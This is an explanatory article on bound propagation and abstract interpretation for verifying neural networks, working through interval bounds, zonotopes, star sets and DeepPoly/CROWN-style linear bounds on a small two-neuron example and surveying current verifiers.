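# Bound Propagation and Abstract Interpretation for Neural Network Verification

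## What does it mean to bound a neural network's outputs?

Bound propagation and abstract interpretation are overlapping names for a family of methods that prove statements about a neural network's behaviour on a whole set of inputs at once. These methods start from a description of the input set, carry it through the network one operation at a time, and end with a set that contains every output the network can produce on those inputs. If everything in the final set is acceptable, so is every output. Patrick and Radhia Cousot set out abstract interpretation in 1977 as a way to analyse computer programs, and researchers applied it to neural networks in 2018.

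People want such proofs because a small change to an input can flip a network's answer, which is a well-documented weakness. For example, light vandalism on a stop sign can cause an autonomous vehicle to miss it (Albarghouthi, 2021, *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*).

### Networks, input regions and properties

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a vector x, computes Wx + b with a fixed weight matrix W and vector b, and applies an activation function to each coordinate of the result. The most common activation function in this literature is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which maps each coordinate z to max(0, z). A positive z passes through unchanged (the neuron is on), and a negative z becomes 0 (the neuron is off). The last layer usually has no activation function. In a classifier, it outputs one score per class, and the network predicts the class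 with the highest score.

A verification problem consists of a network N, an input region X and a set ψ of permitted outputs. The task is to prove that N(X) lies inside ψ (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026, *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*). X typically contains infinitely many inputs, and the network's output must be in ψ for all of them.

Verifiers check narrower conditions than "the network recognises dogs", because nobody can write down mathematically which pictures show a dog. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, remarks that anyone who could would probably not need the network. The most studied of these narrower conditions is local robustness. For an image that the network correctly classifies as class c, the region contains every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most some ε. The network is robust if the score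 of c stays above the score of every rival class i throughout the region. The difference between the two scores is the margin, and a positive lower bound on it over the region proves that the network never scores that rival above c there. An extra layer with weights +1 and −1 can compute the margins, so proving robustness against nine rivals means finding a positive lower bound on each of nine outputs.

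An input region can cover a wide range of situations, not just a small ball around one input. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified properties of prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, which score each possible manoeuvre and choose the one with the lowest score. One property bounds a single output by requiring the score for "no turn" to stay below 1,500 whenever the intruding aircraft is at least 55,947 feet away and much slower than the aircraft using the system.

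### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each anywhere in [−1, 1]. Its hidden layer computes z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2, then h1 = ReLU(z1) and h2 = ReLU(z2). The output is y = h1 + h2. The two ReLUs have four combinations of on and off, and y is a linear function of the inputs for each combination.

| z1 | z2 | where this happens | y | range of y |
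|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x1 ≥ \|x2\| | 2·x1 | [0, 2] |
| on | off | x2 ≥ \|x1\| | x1 + x2 | [0, 2] |
| off | on | −x2 ≥ \|x1\| | x1 − x2 | [0, 2] |
| off | off | −x1 ≥ \|x2\| | 0 | 0 |

The four cases cover the whole input square, so y always lies in [0, 2]. The true range is exactly [0, 2], because y = 2·x1 when x2 = 0, and this takes every value from 0 to 2 as x1 runs from 0 to 1. The network reaches its maximum along the entire edge x1 = 1, where both neurons have nonnegative inputs and x2 cancels out of the sum.

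The property to prove is that y is at most 2.5. The table proves it by showing that the maximum of y is 2. Some sound methods still compute an upper bound above 2.5 for this network, so they fail to prove the property.

### Why not test, and why not enumerate?

Testing runs the network on chosen inputs. One input that violates the property disproves it, but passing a million tests leaves the rest of the region unchecked. The region is finite on a computer, since pixels take finitely many values, but it is too large to check exhaustively. A handwritten digit from the standard MNIST dataset has 784 pixels. With 256 grey levels, at least 26 levels lie within 0.1 of any given pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, so the region around one digit holds more than 10^1100 images. An adversarial attack, which deliberately searches for bad inputs, is far more efficient than random sampling, but *Reachability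 in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) points out that neither testing nor attacks can guarantee the absence of errors.

Another approach, based on the table above, is to fix which neurons are on and which are off, which makes the network linear. Finding its maximum is then a linear program, the problem of optimising a linear function under linear inequalities, which computers solve quickly. But a network with n ReLUs has up to 2^n on/off patterns, or about 2 × 10^90 for each of the collision-avoidance networks, which have 300 ReLUs. Katz and colleagues avoided enumerating them with an algorithm that splits a neuron into its on and off cases only when it has to. In their experiments, it could ignore or discard many of the ReLUs.

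Deciding whether a region contains an input with a forbidden output is NP-complete, so every known exact method has a running time that explodes with size on some instances. Sälzer and Lange showed this holds even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, repairing flaws in the original proof by Katz and colleagues. They also showed that the problem becomes easy once the number of nonlinear neurons has a fixed limit, so the difficulty comes from the ReLUs and not from the size of the weight matrices. In practice, exact methods can handle larger networks than these results might suggest, but still not large enough ones. Albarghouthi estimated in 2021 that they could handle around a hundred thousand ReLUs. Singh and colleagues used an approximate analysis based on linear bounds for an image network with 13.6 million neurons, although such an analysis can finish without proving anything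 useful.

### What "proved" and "not proved" mean

Let M be the true maximum of y over the region, and let U be the upper bound that a method computes. The method is sound if U ≥ M for every network and region. A sound method therefore never certifies a false property, because if U ≤ 2.5, then M ≤ 2.5.

The converse fails. If U is 3, the true maximum could be 2.9 or 2, and we cannot tell which from U alone. A method that may leave a true property unproved in this way is incomplete. Given enough time, a complete method either proves the property or produces a counterexample, a concrete input that violates it. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) attributes the advantage of incomplete methods to the fact that a robustness certifier does not have to detect networks that are not robust, which makes fast approximation possible.

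When an incomplete method fails to prove a property, the property may still hold, so the result should be reported as "unknown". The literature is sometimes loose on this point. For example, *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh et al., 2026) states that when verification fails, at least one input in the region violates the property. This is true of a complete verifier but not of the linear bounds *FAME* relies on, which the paper correctly describes a few lines later as sound but conservative.

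Either an attack or branch and bound can resolve an unknown result. An attack searches for an input with y above 2.5, and finding one proves the property false. Every input tried gives a value of y no greater than M, so M lies between the largest value found and the sound upper bound U. Branch and bound splits the region, or the on/off cases of some neurons, into parts and bounds each part separately. Given enough time, this makes an incomplete method complete.

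Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which the method proves that the answer holds across the whole region. Inputs for which the method is inconclusive count as failures, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on the network's real robustness. A better method can raise it without any change to the network.

A soundness proof covers only the stated input region, and it usually treats the network as a function on real numbers. Computers round their results, and Albarghouthi warns that a network verified over the reals may not be robust when its bit-level behaviour is considered.

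### Abstract interpretation

For a function F and a set S, F(S) denotes the set of all outputs of F on members of S. Verifying a network N on an input region X would be trivial if we could compute N(X) exactly, but this is generally infeasible because N(X) may consist of an astronomical number of pieces when N is large. Abstract interpretation replaces arbitrary sets with sets that are easier to compute with.

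The first choice is an abstract domain, a family of shapes that each have a short description. Boxes, the simplest domain, describe infinitely many vectors using only a lower and an upper limit for each neuron. Richer domains, such as zonotopes or pairs of linear bounds, also record how neurons vary together. The concretization function, usually written γ, maps a description to the set it describes. In the small network, γ maps "z1 in [−2, 2], z2 in [−2, 2]" to the full square of pairs (z1, z2).

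The second choice is a rule for each operation in the network. An abstract transformer F♯ takes the description of a set going into F and returns a description of a set coming out. It is sound if nothing gets lost, that is, if for every description a

F(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(F♯(a)).

On boxes, the ReLU rule maps the interval [l, u] to [max(0, l), max(0, u)], so [−2, 2] becomes [0, 2]. This is sound because ReLU never decreases, so any z between l and u has an output between ReLU(l) and ReLU(u).

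If each layer's abstract transformer is sound, their composition is sound too. Suppose the network applies F and then G, and a describes a set γ(a) that contains the input region X. Then F(X) lies inside F(γ(a)), which lies inside γ(F♯(a)) because F♯ is sound. Likewise, G(F(X)) lies inside G(γ(F♯(a))), which lies inside γ(G♯(F♯(a))) because G♯ is sound. The argument repeats for any number of layers. Besides soundness, it uses only the fact that enlarging a set of inputs never removes any outputs.

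This argument lets a researcher prove the transformers for addition, matrix multiplication and ReLU sound once each, then chain them through any architecture built from those operations without a new proof. The method then checks whether the concretization of the final description lies inside ψ. If it does, the property holds for every input in X.

Exactness does not compose in the same way. In the small network, the intervals for z1 and z2 are both as tight as possible, since each value ranges over all of [−2, 2]. But the square they form contains the point (2, 2), which no input produces, because z1 = 2 requires x2 = 1 and z2 = 2 requires x2 = −1. The square is an over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable value and some unreachable ones. Each later transformer has to account for the unreachable points too.

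### Pre-activation bounds and relaxation

Most of the methods need pre-activation bounds for every ReLU, meaning a lower bound l and an upper bound u on its input z over the whole region. In the first hidden layer, these are easy to compute exactly. Over a box with centre x0 and radius ε in every coordinate, the largest value of c·x + d is c·x0 + d + ε(|c1| + … + |cn|), and the smallest is the same expression with −ε in place of ε. For z1 = x1 + x2, the value at the centre is 0 and the ε term is 2, so l = −2 and u = 2. The bounds for z2 are the same. Deeper in a network, the inputs to a neuron have already passed through ReLUs, and l and u are then usually conservative estimates, with l at or below the true minimum and u at or above the true maximum.

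If l ≥ 0, the neuron is on for every input in the region, and the ReLU returns its input unchanged. If u ≤ 0, the neuron is off throughout the region and outputs 0. In both cases the neuron is stable, and a method can replace it with a linear function without losing precision. A neuron with l < 0 < u is unstable. If every neuron were stable, the whole network would be linear over the region, and the formula above would give its exact range. With k unstable neurons, there are at most 2^k on/off patterns to consider, regardless of the network's size. Loose pre-activation bounds cause a further loss of precision because they can make a neuron look unstable when its true range lies entirely on one side of zero. Both neurons in the small network are unstable even with exact bounds.

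For unstable neurons, a method needs a relaxation, which replaces the nonlinear function with a simpler set, usually a convex one, that contains the function's graph. The graph of ReLU between l = −2 and u = 2 is a bent line from (−2, 0) through (0, 0) to (2, 2). The smallest convex set containing it is the triangle with those three corners, called the triangle relaxation. Linear inequalities describe the triangle, so a linear program can handle it without splitting into cases. But the triangle also contains points that are not on the graph, such as (0, 1), where a neuron with input 0 has output 1. A bound that holds for the whole triangle also holds for the real neuron, but it must allow for that output of 1, which introduces slack into the computed bound on y.

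## What do intervals lose, and how do zonotopes recover part of it?

The simplest abstract domain keeps only one interval for each neuron. Ramon Moore set out the rules for calculating with intervals in his 1966 book *Interval Analysis*, and interval bound propagation (IBP) uses them to pass a box of inputs through a neural network. IBP takes very little computation, but it loses information about how neurons depend on one another. Zonotopes keep part of that information but take more computation.

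### Interval bound propagation

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe each layer's box by a centre c and a radius r, two vectors with one entry per neuron. A layer that computes Wx + b turns them into

c′ = Wc + b and r′ = |W|r,

where |W| holds the absolute values of the entries of W. The first formula is an ordinary pass through the layer. The second extends the earlier formula for first-layer bounds, which had the same ε for every input, to a separate radius for each neuron. An output is furthest above its value at the centre when every input moves by its full radius in the direction of its weight's sign.

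For the activation step, IBP computes the two ends of each interval, l = c − r and u = c + r, applies the activation to both, and converts the result back to a centre and a radius. This extends the earlier ReLU rule for boxes to any activation that never decreases, including sigmoid and tanh. The conversion is worthwhile because a matrix layer needs two matrix products in centre-radius form and four if the method tracks the ends directly. Gowal and colleagues estimate that bounding a network over a whole region takes about as much computation as two forward passes, so they could compute the bounds at every step of training. Training this way produces networks on which the bounds are fairly tight, but on arbitrary networks they are often loose.

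In the small network, ReLU turns the hidden intervals [−2, 2] into [0, 2], with centre 1 and radius 1. The output layer adds the two neurons, which gives centre 2 and radius 2, so IBP bounds y within [0, 4]. This interval is twice as wide as the true range, and IBP cannot prove that y is at most 2.5.

### The dependency problem

For every x in [−1, 1], x − x is 0, but interval arithmetic gives [−2, 2]. It gets the upper bound by subtracting the smallest value of the second term from the largest value of the first, as if the two terms could vary independently. This is called the dependency problem.

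In a neural network, the problem appears when one quantity reaches a later neuron by several routes. Suppose two neurons both compute x and a neuron in the next layer subtracts one from the other. Both intervals are correct and have radius 1, but the box does not record that the two neurons always agree, so IBP gives the difference a radius of 1 + 1 = 2. If a single layer did the whole calculation, its weight on x would be 1 − 1 = 0 and IBP would give the exact answer.

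The same thing happens in the small network even without its ReLUs. The sum z1 + z2 is 2·x1, which lies in [−2, 2], but IBP gives [−4, 4] because its bounds allow x2 to be +1 in z1 and −1 in z2 at the same time. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) compares IBP's boxes with optimal boxes, the smallest ones that contain all reachable values. The two coincide after the first linear layer, but IBP computes each later box from the previous one, so the excess accumulates.

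This loss particularly affects margins. Suppose a classifier gives the correct class a score of 2·h1 + 1 and its rival a score of 2·h1, with h1 in [0, 2]. The margin is always 1, but IBP bounds the scores separately, in [1, 5] and [0, 4], so its lower bound on the margin is 1 − 4 = −3. Gowal and colleagues avoid this loss by merging the subtraction into the last linear layer before computing bounds. The merged layer has a weight of 2 − 2 = 0 on h1, so the lower bound is 1 and the proof succeeds. This works only for the last layer, because a ReLU separates any two earlier layers.

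### Affine forms and zonotopes

A way around the dependency problem is to store each neuron's value as a formula rather than as a pair of numbers. An affine form is an expression

c + g1·e1 + g2·e2 + … + gm·em,

where c and the weights g are fixed numbers and each e is a noise symbol, an unknown that can take any value between −1 and 1. Neurons may use the same symbols. If two neurons both have the form e1, their difference is e1 − e1 = 0, and the x minus x problem disappears.

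A zonotope is the set of points that a list of affine forms with shared symbols can produce. In matrix notation, it is the set of all c + Ge with every entry of e in [−1, 1], where the columns of G are called generators. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) describes it as every point reachable by starting at the centre c and moving along each generator by any multiple between −1 and 1. A zonotope is always convex and symmetric about its centre. The interval for one neuron is its entry in c plus or minus the sum of the absolute values in its row of G.

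Zonotopes represent the output of a linear layer exactly, because substituting x = c + Ge into Wx + b gives (Wc + b) + (WG)e, which is another zonotope. IBP takes absolute values of the weights at every layer, so positive and negative contributions can no longer cancel in later layers. Zonotope propagation multiplies the signed matrices together first and takes absolute values only to compute an interval.

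Static analysers for ordinary programs used this representation before neural network analysers did. Fluctuat, which the French atomic energy commission (CEA) has developed since 2001, tracks floating-point errors in C and Ada programs by writing each variable as a linear expression in noise symbols. Timon Gehr and colleagues brought zonotopes to neural networks in 2018 with the analyser AI2. According to *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (2026), AI2 can automatically prove safety and robustness properties of convolutional networks and covers fully connected, convolutional and max-pooling layers with one general scheme. AI2 represents each layer as a conditional affine transformation, a function that applies one of several linear maps depending on which conditions the input meets. ReLU fits this pattern because it multiplies its input by 1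 if the input is positive and by 0 otherwise, and max pooling fits because it copies the largest input.

One example from AI2 shows how much a single linear layer can gain. Two neurons have the forms

x1 = 1 + 0.5·e1 + 0.5·e2 and x2 = 2 + 0.5·e1 + 0.5·e3,

so x1 lies in [0, 2] and x2 in [1, 3]. They share e1, which means that they tend to rise and fall together. The next layer computes 2·x1 − x2. Intervals put the result between 2·0 − 3 = −3 and 2·2 − 1 = 3. The affine form is 0.5·e1 + e2 − 0.5·e3, because the constants cancel and so does half of the weight on e1, and its range is [−2, 2].

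### The ReLU rule

A zonotope cannot represent the output of an unstable ReLU exactly, because the graph of ReLU bends and an affine form is straight. The usual sound rule comes from DeepZ, an analyser that Gagandeep Singh, Timon Gehr and colleagues published in 2018. It encloses the graph between l and u in a straight band and uses one new noise symbol to cover the band's thickness. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) states the rule in a convenient form.

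The slope of the band follows from making it as thin as possible. For a slope λ between 0 and 1, the gap ReLU(z) − λz is 0 at z = 0 and grows towards both ends of the interval. It reaches −λl at z = l and (1 − λ)u at z = u. The band must be as thick as the larger of these two numbers. Raising λ increases the first and decreases the second, so the larger one is smallest where they are equal. Setting −λl = (1 − λ)u gives

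λ = u/(u − l),

and the gap at both ends is then −ul/(u − l). Call half of this gap μ. The output of the neuron lies between λz and λz + 2μ, so the new affine form is

h = λz + μ + μ·e_new.

Here z is the neuron's whole affine form, so h keeps every old symbol with its coefficient multiplied by λ. The symbol e_new is independent of the others and is introduced for this neuron alone. A stable neuron needs no new symbol.

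Between l and u, the band forms a parallelogram of area −ul. The triangle relaxation, which is the smallest convex set for an unstable neuron, has area −ul/2. The zonotope has twice this area for every unstable neuron because it must be centrally symmetric, which a triangle cannot be. *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2022) penalises the triangle's area during training to make networks easier to verify.

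For the small network, let x1 = e1 and x2 = e2. The first layer gives z1 = e1 + e2 and z2 = e1 − e2, both in [−2, 2]. With l = −2 and u = 2, the slope is 2/4 = 1/2 and μ is 4/8 = 1/2, so

h1 = 0.5·e1 + 0.5·e2 + 0.5 + 0.5·e3 and
h2 = 0.5·e1 − 0.5·e2 + 0.5 + 0.5·e4.

The two e2 terms cancel in the sum, so the output is y = 1 + e1 + 0.5·e3 + 0.5·e4, where e1 is x1 and e3 and e4 are new symbols. The coefficients of the three symbols add up to 2, so y lies in [−1, 3].

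The zonotope tightens the upper bound from 4 to 3 because x2 can no longer take two values at once, but it loosens the lower bound from 0 to −1. IBP preserves the fact that ReLU never outputs a negative number. The zonotope does not, because the lower edge of its band runs from (−2, −1) to (2, 1), which allows h1 to be as low as −1. The upper bound is still above 2.5, so the property remains unproved.

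Neither domain is always tighter than the other. On the small network, only IBP proves that y is at least −0.5, and only the zonotope analysis proves that y is at most 3.5. Every output lies inside both sets, so a verifier can run both analyses and intersect the results, which gives [0, 3] here.

### Cutting up the input square

Branch and bound can tighten either method by splitting the input region into pieces. The upper bound on y is then the largest upper bound over all the pieces. Athavale and colleagues use a network with the same weights on one quarter of the square, where x1 and x2 both lie in [0, 1]. There z1 ranges over [0, 2], so the first neuron is stable, and only z2, which ranges over [−1, 1], needs a new symbol. They calculate an output range of [0, 3], giving the new symbol a weight of 0.5 and shifting the centre by 0.5, although the rule above gives 0.25 for both when l =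 −1 and u = 1. Their band is sound but twice as thick as necessary, and using 0.25 narrows the output range to [0, 2.5].

This is just enough to prove the property on that quarter, and it can also be proved on the other three. Here are the upper bounds for several ways of cutting the square.

| Where the square is cut | Pieces | IBP | Zonotope |
|---|---|---|---|
| nowhere | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| at x1 = 0 | 2 | 4 | 2.67 |
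| at x1 = 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 2.4 |
| at x2 = 0 | 2 | 3 | 2.67 |
| at x1 = 0 and x2 = 0 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 |
| at x2 = −0.5, 0 and 0.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

Cutting at x1 = 0 or x1 = 0.5 doesn't help IBP, because its error comes from using the largest x2 in z1 and the smallest x2 in z2. On any piece that includes x1 = 1, its bound is 2 plus the width of the x2 interval. IBP therefore needs four strips of width 0.5 in x2 to cover the edge x1 = 1, and these also prove the property everywhere else. The zonotope needs only two pieces if the cut is at x1 = 0.5, although each piece takes more computation. Looser bounds that are faster to compute can therefore compete with tighter ones if they are applied to more pieces, at least if the cuts are in the right place.

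Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe Agate, an early-stage verifier that runs basic IBP with branch and bound on the input region, alongside a search for counterexamples. Splitting the input region suits networks with few inputs, such as the collision-avoidance networks, which have five. Images have far too many inputs, since halving the range of each of the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit just once would produce 2^784 pieces.

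### Generator growth and order reduction

The generator matrix starts with one column per uncertain input. Every unstable neuron adds another, and all of them pass through every later layer. Multiplying W by a generator matrix with m columns takes as much computation as m forward passes, compared with about two for IBP.

Generator matrices quickly become large. The largest network that Gowal and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, has about 230,000 hidden neurons, with 32,768 in its last convolutional layer and about 197,000 before it. If one in ten of those earlier neurons were unstable, the zonotope would have about 19,700 new symbols in addition to the 3,072 for the input values. A full generator matrix for the last convolutional layer would then contain about 745 million numbers, or 3 gigabytes at 32 bits each. IBP stores 65,536 numbers for the same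 layer.

Order reduction limits this growth by replacing many generators with fewer that cover at least the same set. The order of a zonotope is the number of its generators divided by its dimension. The simplest method encloses the combined contribution of some chosen generators in a box. The box needs one generator per coordinate, whose length is the sum of the absolute values of the chosen generators in that coordinate. This is sound because the box contains every combination of the old generators. It also discards every relation between neurons that the chosen generators carried, so boxing all the generators turns the zonotope into an interval vector.

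The output bounds depend heavily on which generators are boxed. After the ReLUs of the small network, the generators for (h1, h2) are (0.5, 0.5), (0.5, −0.5), (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5). Boxing the last two changes nothing, since they already form a box. Boxing the second one together with them gives a radius of 1 in each coordinate, and the output becomes 1 + e1 plus two independent symbols of weight 1, so y lies in [−2, 4]. The second generator carried x2, which cancels in the sum, but boxing prevents that cancellation. A reduction method based only on generator size cannot account for this, because whether a generator cancels depends on later layers.

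A method that needs only approximate bounds can avoid the full matrix. De Palma and colleagues describe a training method, COLT, that estimates zonotope bounds with Cauchy random projections. It multiplies the generator matrix by a small random matrix and uses the spread of the resulting numbers to estimate the sum of absolute values in each row. Because an estimate may fall below the true sum, it can guide training but cannot certify anything by itself.

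### Constrained zonotopes and star sets

The parallelogram around an unstable ReLU contains points that are plainly impossible, such as a negative output. Constrained zonotopes remove them by adding linear conditions on the noise symbols. Debbas and colleagues, following earlier work on PyRAT's constrained domain, add two conditions for each unstable neuron, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z. Written out for h1 in the small network, they are

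0.5·e1 + 0.5·e2 + 0.5·e3 + 0.5 ≥ 0 and −0.5·e1 − 0.5·e2 + 0.5·e3 + 0.5 ≥ 0.

The two conditions cut off the parts of the parallelogram below the graph, leaving exactly the triangle relaxation. The set no longer has to be symmetric. Linear layers still lose no precision, since they change the centre and the generators but not the conditions.

However, adding up absolute values no longer gives the tightest bounds, so finding the largest value of a neuron takes a linear program. For the small network, the bounds are [0, 3]. The lower bound returns to 0, but the upper bound stays at 3 because the triangle and the parallelogram have the same upper edge. The point x1 = 1, x2 = 0 with h1 = h2 = 1.5 satisfies every condition and reaches that bound.

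Star sets are closely related to constrained zonotopes. A star set consists of a centre, a list of basis vectors and linear constraints on the vectors' coefficients, which need not lie between −1 and 1. Two verifiers in the report by Ladner and colleagues, nnenum and NNV, use star sets as their main representation. A verifier can pass a star set through an unstable ReLU exactly by splitting it in two. It adds the constraint z ≥ 0 to one half, where the ReLU leaves z unchanged, and z ≤ 0 to the other, where the ReLU outputs 0. Both halves are still star sets after the ReLU.

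For the small network, two cuts produce four stars, one for each row of the table of on/off patterns, and a linear program on each star finds that row's maximum. The largest maximum is 2, so the property holds. The computation is exact, but in the worst case the number of stars doubles with every unstable neuron.

NNV therefore starts with steps that need less computation. It first simulates the network on a fixed number of samples to look for a counterexample. Next it propagates over-approximate stars, which use a relaxation instead of a cut. If those are too loose, it tries a tighter approximation with a zonotope pre-filter, which quickly computes bounds to find neurons that are certainly on or off, so fewer neurons need linear programs. It uses exact analysis, where possible, only if all these steps are inconclusive.

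### Polynomial zonotopes

Straight bands fit nonlinear functions poorly. A polynomial zonotope allows powers and products of the noise symbols, so its enclosure of a neuron's output can be curved.

The gain is visible on the small network. On the interval [−2, 2], the parabola z/2 + z²/4 + 1/8 never differs from ReLU(z) by more than 1/8. The centre line of the zonotope's band differs by up to 1/2. Using the parabola for both neurons and adding the results gives

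y = x1 + (x1² + x2²)/2 + 1/4, with an error of at most 1/4.

The x1·x2 terms from the two squares have opposite signs and cancel. The right-hand side is largest at x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 or −1, where it is 2.25, so y is at most 2.5. This proves the property in one pass, without splitting the input region or any neuron. The lower bound is −0.5, which is better than the ordinary zonotope's −1 but worse than IBP's 0.

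Finding the range of a polynomial is easy in this example because x1 and x2 appear in separate terms. In general it is much harder than adding up absolute values, and the number of terms grows with each layer because squaring multiplies terms together. Recent work applies polynomial zonotopes to problems where the relations between quantities are inherently nonlinear. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) concerns systems with learned components, and *Formally Verifying Analog Neural Networks Under Process Variations Using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2026) concerns networks built as analog circuits, whose components vary from chip to chip.

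### Zonotopes in current verifiers

CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, is one of two tools described by Ladner and colleagues that build mainly on zonotopes. It encloses a network's output set in a zonotope and processes many zonotopes at once on a graphics processor. When the enclosure is too large, it splits input ranges and neurons simultaneously. It also works backwards from the property, repeatedly tightening an enclosure of the inputs that might be unsafe so that it can ignore the rest of the region. It can also handle closed-loop problems, in which the network controls a dynamic system such as a car. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses CORA and its zonotopes to verify properties of language models.

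PyRAT, from the CEA's List institute, offers several zonotopic domains. The accuracy of such an analysis depends heavily on the abstract domain, as *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) points out. On a CPU, PyRAT also accounts for floating-point rounding, which the textbook rules above ignore. It splits the inputs for small problems and the neurons for larger ReLU networks. In 2026 its developers extended it to properties that involve several inputs or several networks, using zonotopes that record the relations between them.

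The dependency problem also affects properties of this kind. Global robustness, for example, requires that no two nearby inputs anywhere in a large region receive different confident answers. Bounding the network separately on each input and subtracting the results ignores the relationship between the inputs, just as interval arithmetic ignores that both terms in x − x are the same. In the small network, z1 lies in [−2, 2] for both inputs, so subtraction allows a difference of up to 4. If the two inputs differ by at most 0.1 in each coordinate, the true difference in z1 is at most 0.2.

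Athavale and colleagues avoid this loss by propagating a third zonotope for the difference itself, alongside the zonotopes for the two runs. Through a linear layer, the difference Δ becomes WΔ because the bias cancels. For a ReLU, they rewrite ReLU(x) − ReLU(y) as ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − Δ), so that the bound uses what is already known about Δ. The zonotopes must share their generators, or the result is no tighter than plain subtraction. The earlier verifier for confidence-based global robustness, which relies on a specialised satisfiability solver, scaled to 15 ReLUs. Athavale and colleagues' tool, TwoSafe, scales to networks with 500 ReLUs and to networks with six layers of 50. They also checked the core of the soundness proof in Isabelle, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

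Debbas and colleagues study how far the output of a quantized network can stray from that of the original over an input region. Quantized networks store weights and activations as integers with few bits to save memory and time. A quantized activation is a staircase function that rounds its input to an integer, then clamps it to the range from 0 to a maximum C. Enclosing the rounding and the clamping separately would add two noise symbols for each neuron. They instead enclose the combined function in a single band, which adds only one, and prove that no thinner straight band exists. For an input range of [−2, 2] and C of at least 2, the band has slope 4/7 and its new symbol has weight 5/7. An ordinary ReLU on the same range needs a weight of 1/2, and the difference is due to the steps of the staircase.

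On the collision-avoidance networks, plain zonotopes were on average nearly 300 times faster than the symbolic analysis in QEBVerif, an earlier tool for the same task, and gave reasonable but not always tighter bounds. At the two smallest input radii, constrained zonotopes gave error bounds about 70–85% narrower on average than QEBVerif's and took 65–80% less time. The version with only two conditions for each neuron gave intervals less than 0.6% wider than the complete version and ran 35–46% faster. The improvement over QEBVerif varied with the number of bits, and at larger radii QEBVerif's symbolic analysis, which builds on polyhedral bounds, was tighter.

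## How do DeepPoly and CROWN bound a network with linear functions?

A zonotope gains a noise symbol with every unstable ReLU. DeepPoly and CROWN avoid this growth by working backwards from an output until the network's inputs are the only variables left. The result is a pair of linear functions that hold for every input x in the region:

a·x + b ≤ f(x) ≤ a′·x + b′.

Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) call this family of methods linear relaxation-based perturbation analysis (LiRPA) in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*.

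### One upper line and one lower line

Three inequalities describe the triangle relaxation of an unstable neuron h = ReLU(z) whose input lies between l and u:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Rüdiger Ehlers used these inequalities in his 2017 verifier Planet, which passed them to a linear programming solver. The third inequality bounds the graph from above by the line through its two ends, (l, 0) and (u, u). Because ReLU is convex, any straight line that is on or above the graph at both ends is also on or above it everywhere in between.

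DeepPoly and CROWN keep the triangle's upper line but replace its two lower edges with a single line, h ≥ αz, with a slope α between 0 and 1. If an analysis without a solver kept both edges, it would have to carry two versions of every expression that contains h, and k unstable neurons could produce 2^k versions. The single lower line is sound because αz is a weighted average of 0 and z, and h is at least as large as both. The region between the upper and lower lines contains the whole triangle plus some area below it.

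In the small network, both neurons have l = −2 and u = 2. Their upper line is z/2 + 1, and their lower line is αz.

### Back-substitution

The two lines turn the network into a chain of linear inequalities, which an algorithm can follow from the output to the input. To find a lower bound on an output, it does the following:

1. Write the output as a linear expression in the neurons of the last hidden layer, using the output's row of weights. For a margin, start from the difference between the two classes' rows.
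2. Replace each h by one of its lines, depending on the sign of its coefficient. If the coefficient is positive, use the lower line αz. If it is negative, use the upper line, because the expression is smallest when h is largest. A neuron that is always on becomes z, and one that is always off becomes 0.
3. Replace each z by the weighted sum that defines it and collect the terms. In matrix notation, this multiplies the row of coefficients by the layer's weight matrix. The biases go into the constant.
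4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only inputs remain.
5. Find the smallest value of the resulting linear function over the input region. This step is called concretization.

For an upper bound, the two lines swap roles in step 2, and step 5 finds the largest value.

The output of the small network is y = h1 + h2. Both coefficients are positive, so the upper bound uses both upper lines:

y ≤ (z1/2 + 1) + (z2/2 + 1) = (x1 + x2)/2 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 2 = x1 + 2.

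The largest value of x1 + 2 on the square is 3, the same upper bound the zonotope gave. The x2 terms cancel in step 3, before concretization can assign x2 a different value in each. The lower bound uses the lower lines, so y ≥ αz1 + αz2 = 2α·x1. With α = 1 the bound is −2, and with α = 0 it is 0, which is exact.

An upper bound on the output h1 − h2 uses the upper line for h1 and the lower line for h2, so h1 − h2 ≤ z1/2 + 1 − αz2. With α = 0, the right-hand side is at most 2, and the network outputs 2 at x1 = x2 = 1.

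Concretization is also easy for some regions other than boxes. Suppose the region consists of all points x0 + δ where the p-norm of δ is at most ε. The 2-norm is Euclidean length, and the ∞-norm is the largest absolute change in any coordinate. By Hölder's inequality, a·δ is at most ε times the q-norm of a, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, and some δ reaches this value. The largest value of a·x + b is therefore a·x0 + b + ε‖a‖q. For a box, p = ∞ and q = 1, so the last term is the sum of absolute values used for first-layer bounds.

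If the small network's inputs range over the disc of radius 1 instead of the square, p and q are both 2. The coefficients of z1 are (1, 1), with a Euclidean length of 1.41, so z1 and z2 both lie in [−1.41, 1.41]. Back-substitution then gives y ≤ x1 + 1.41 ≤ 2.41, which proves the property on the disc.

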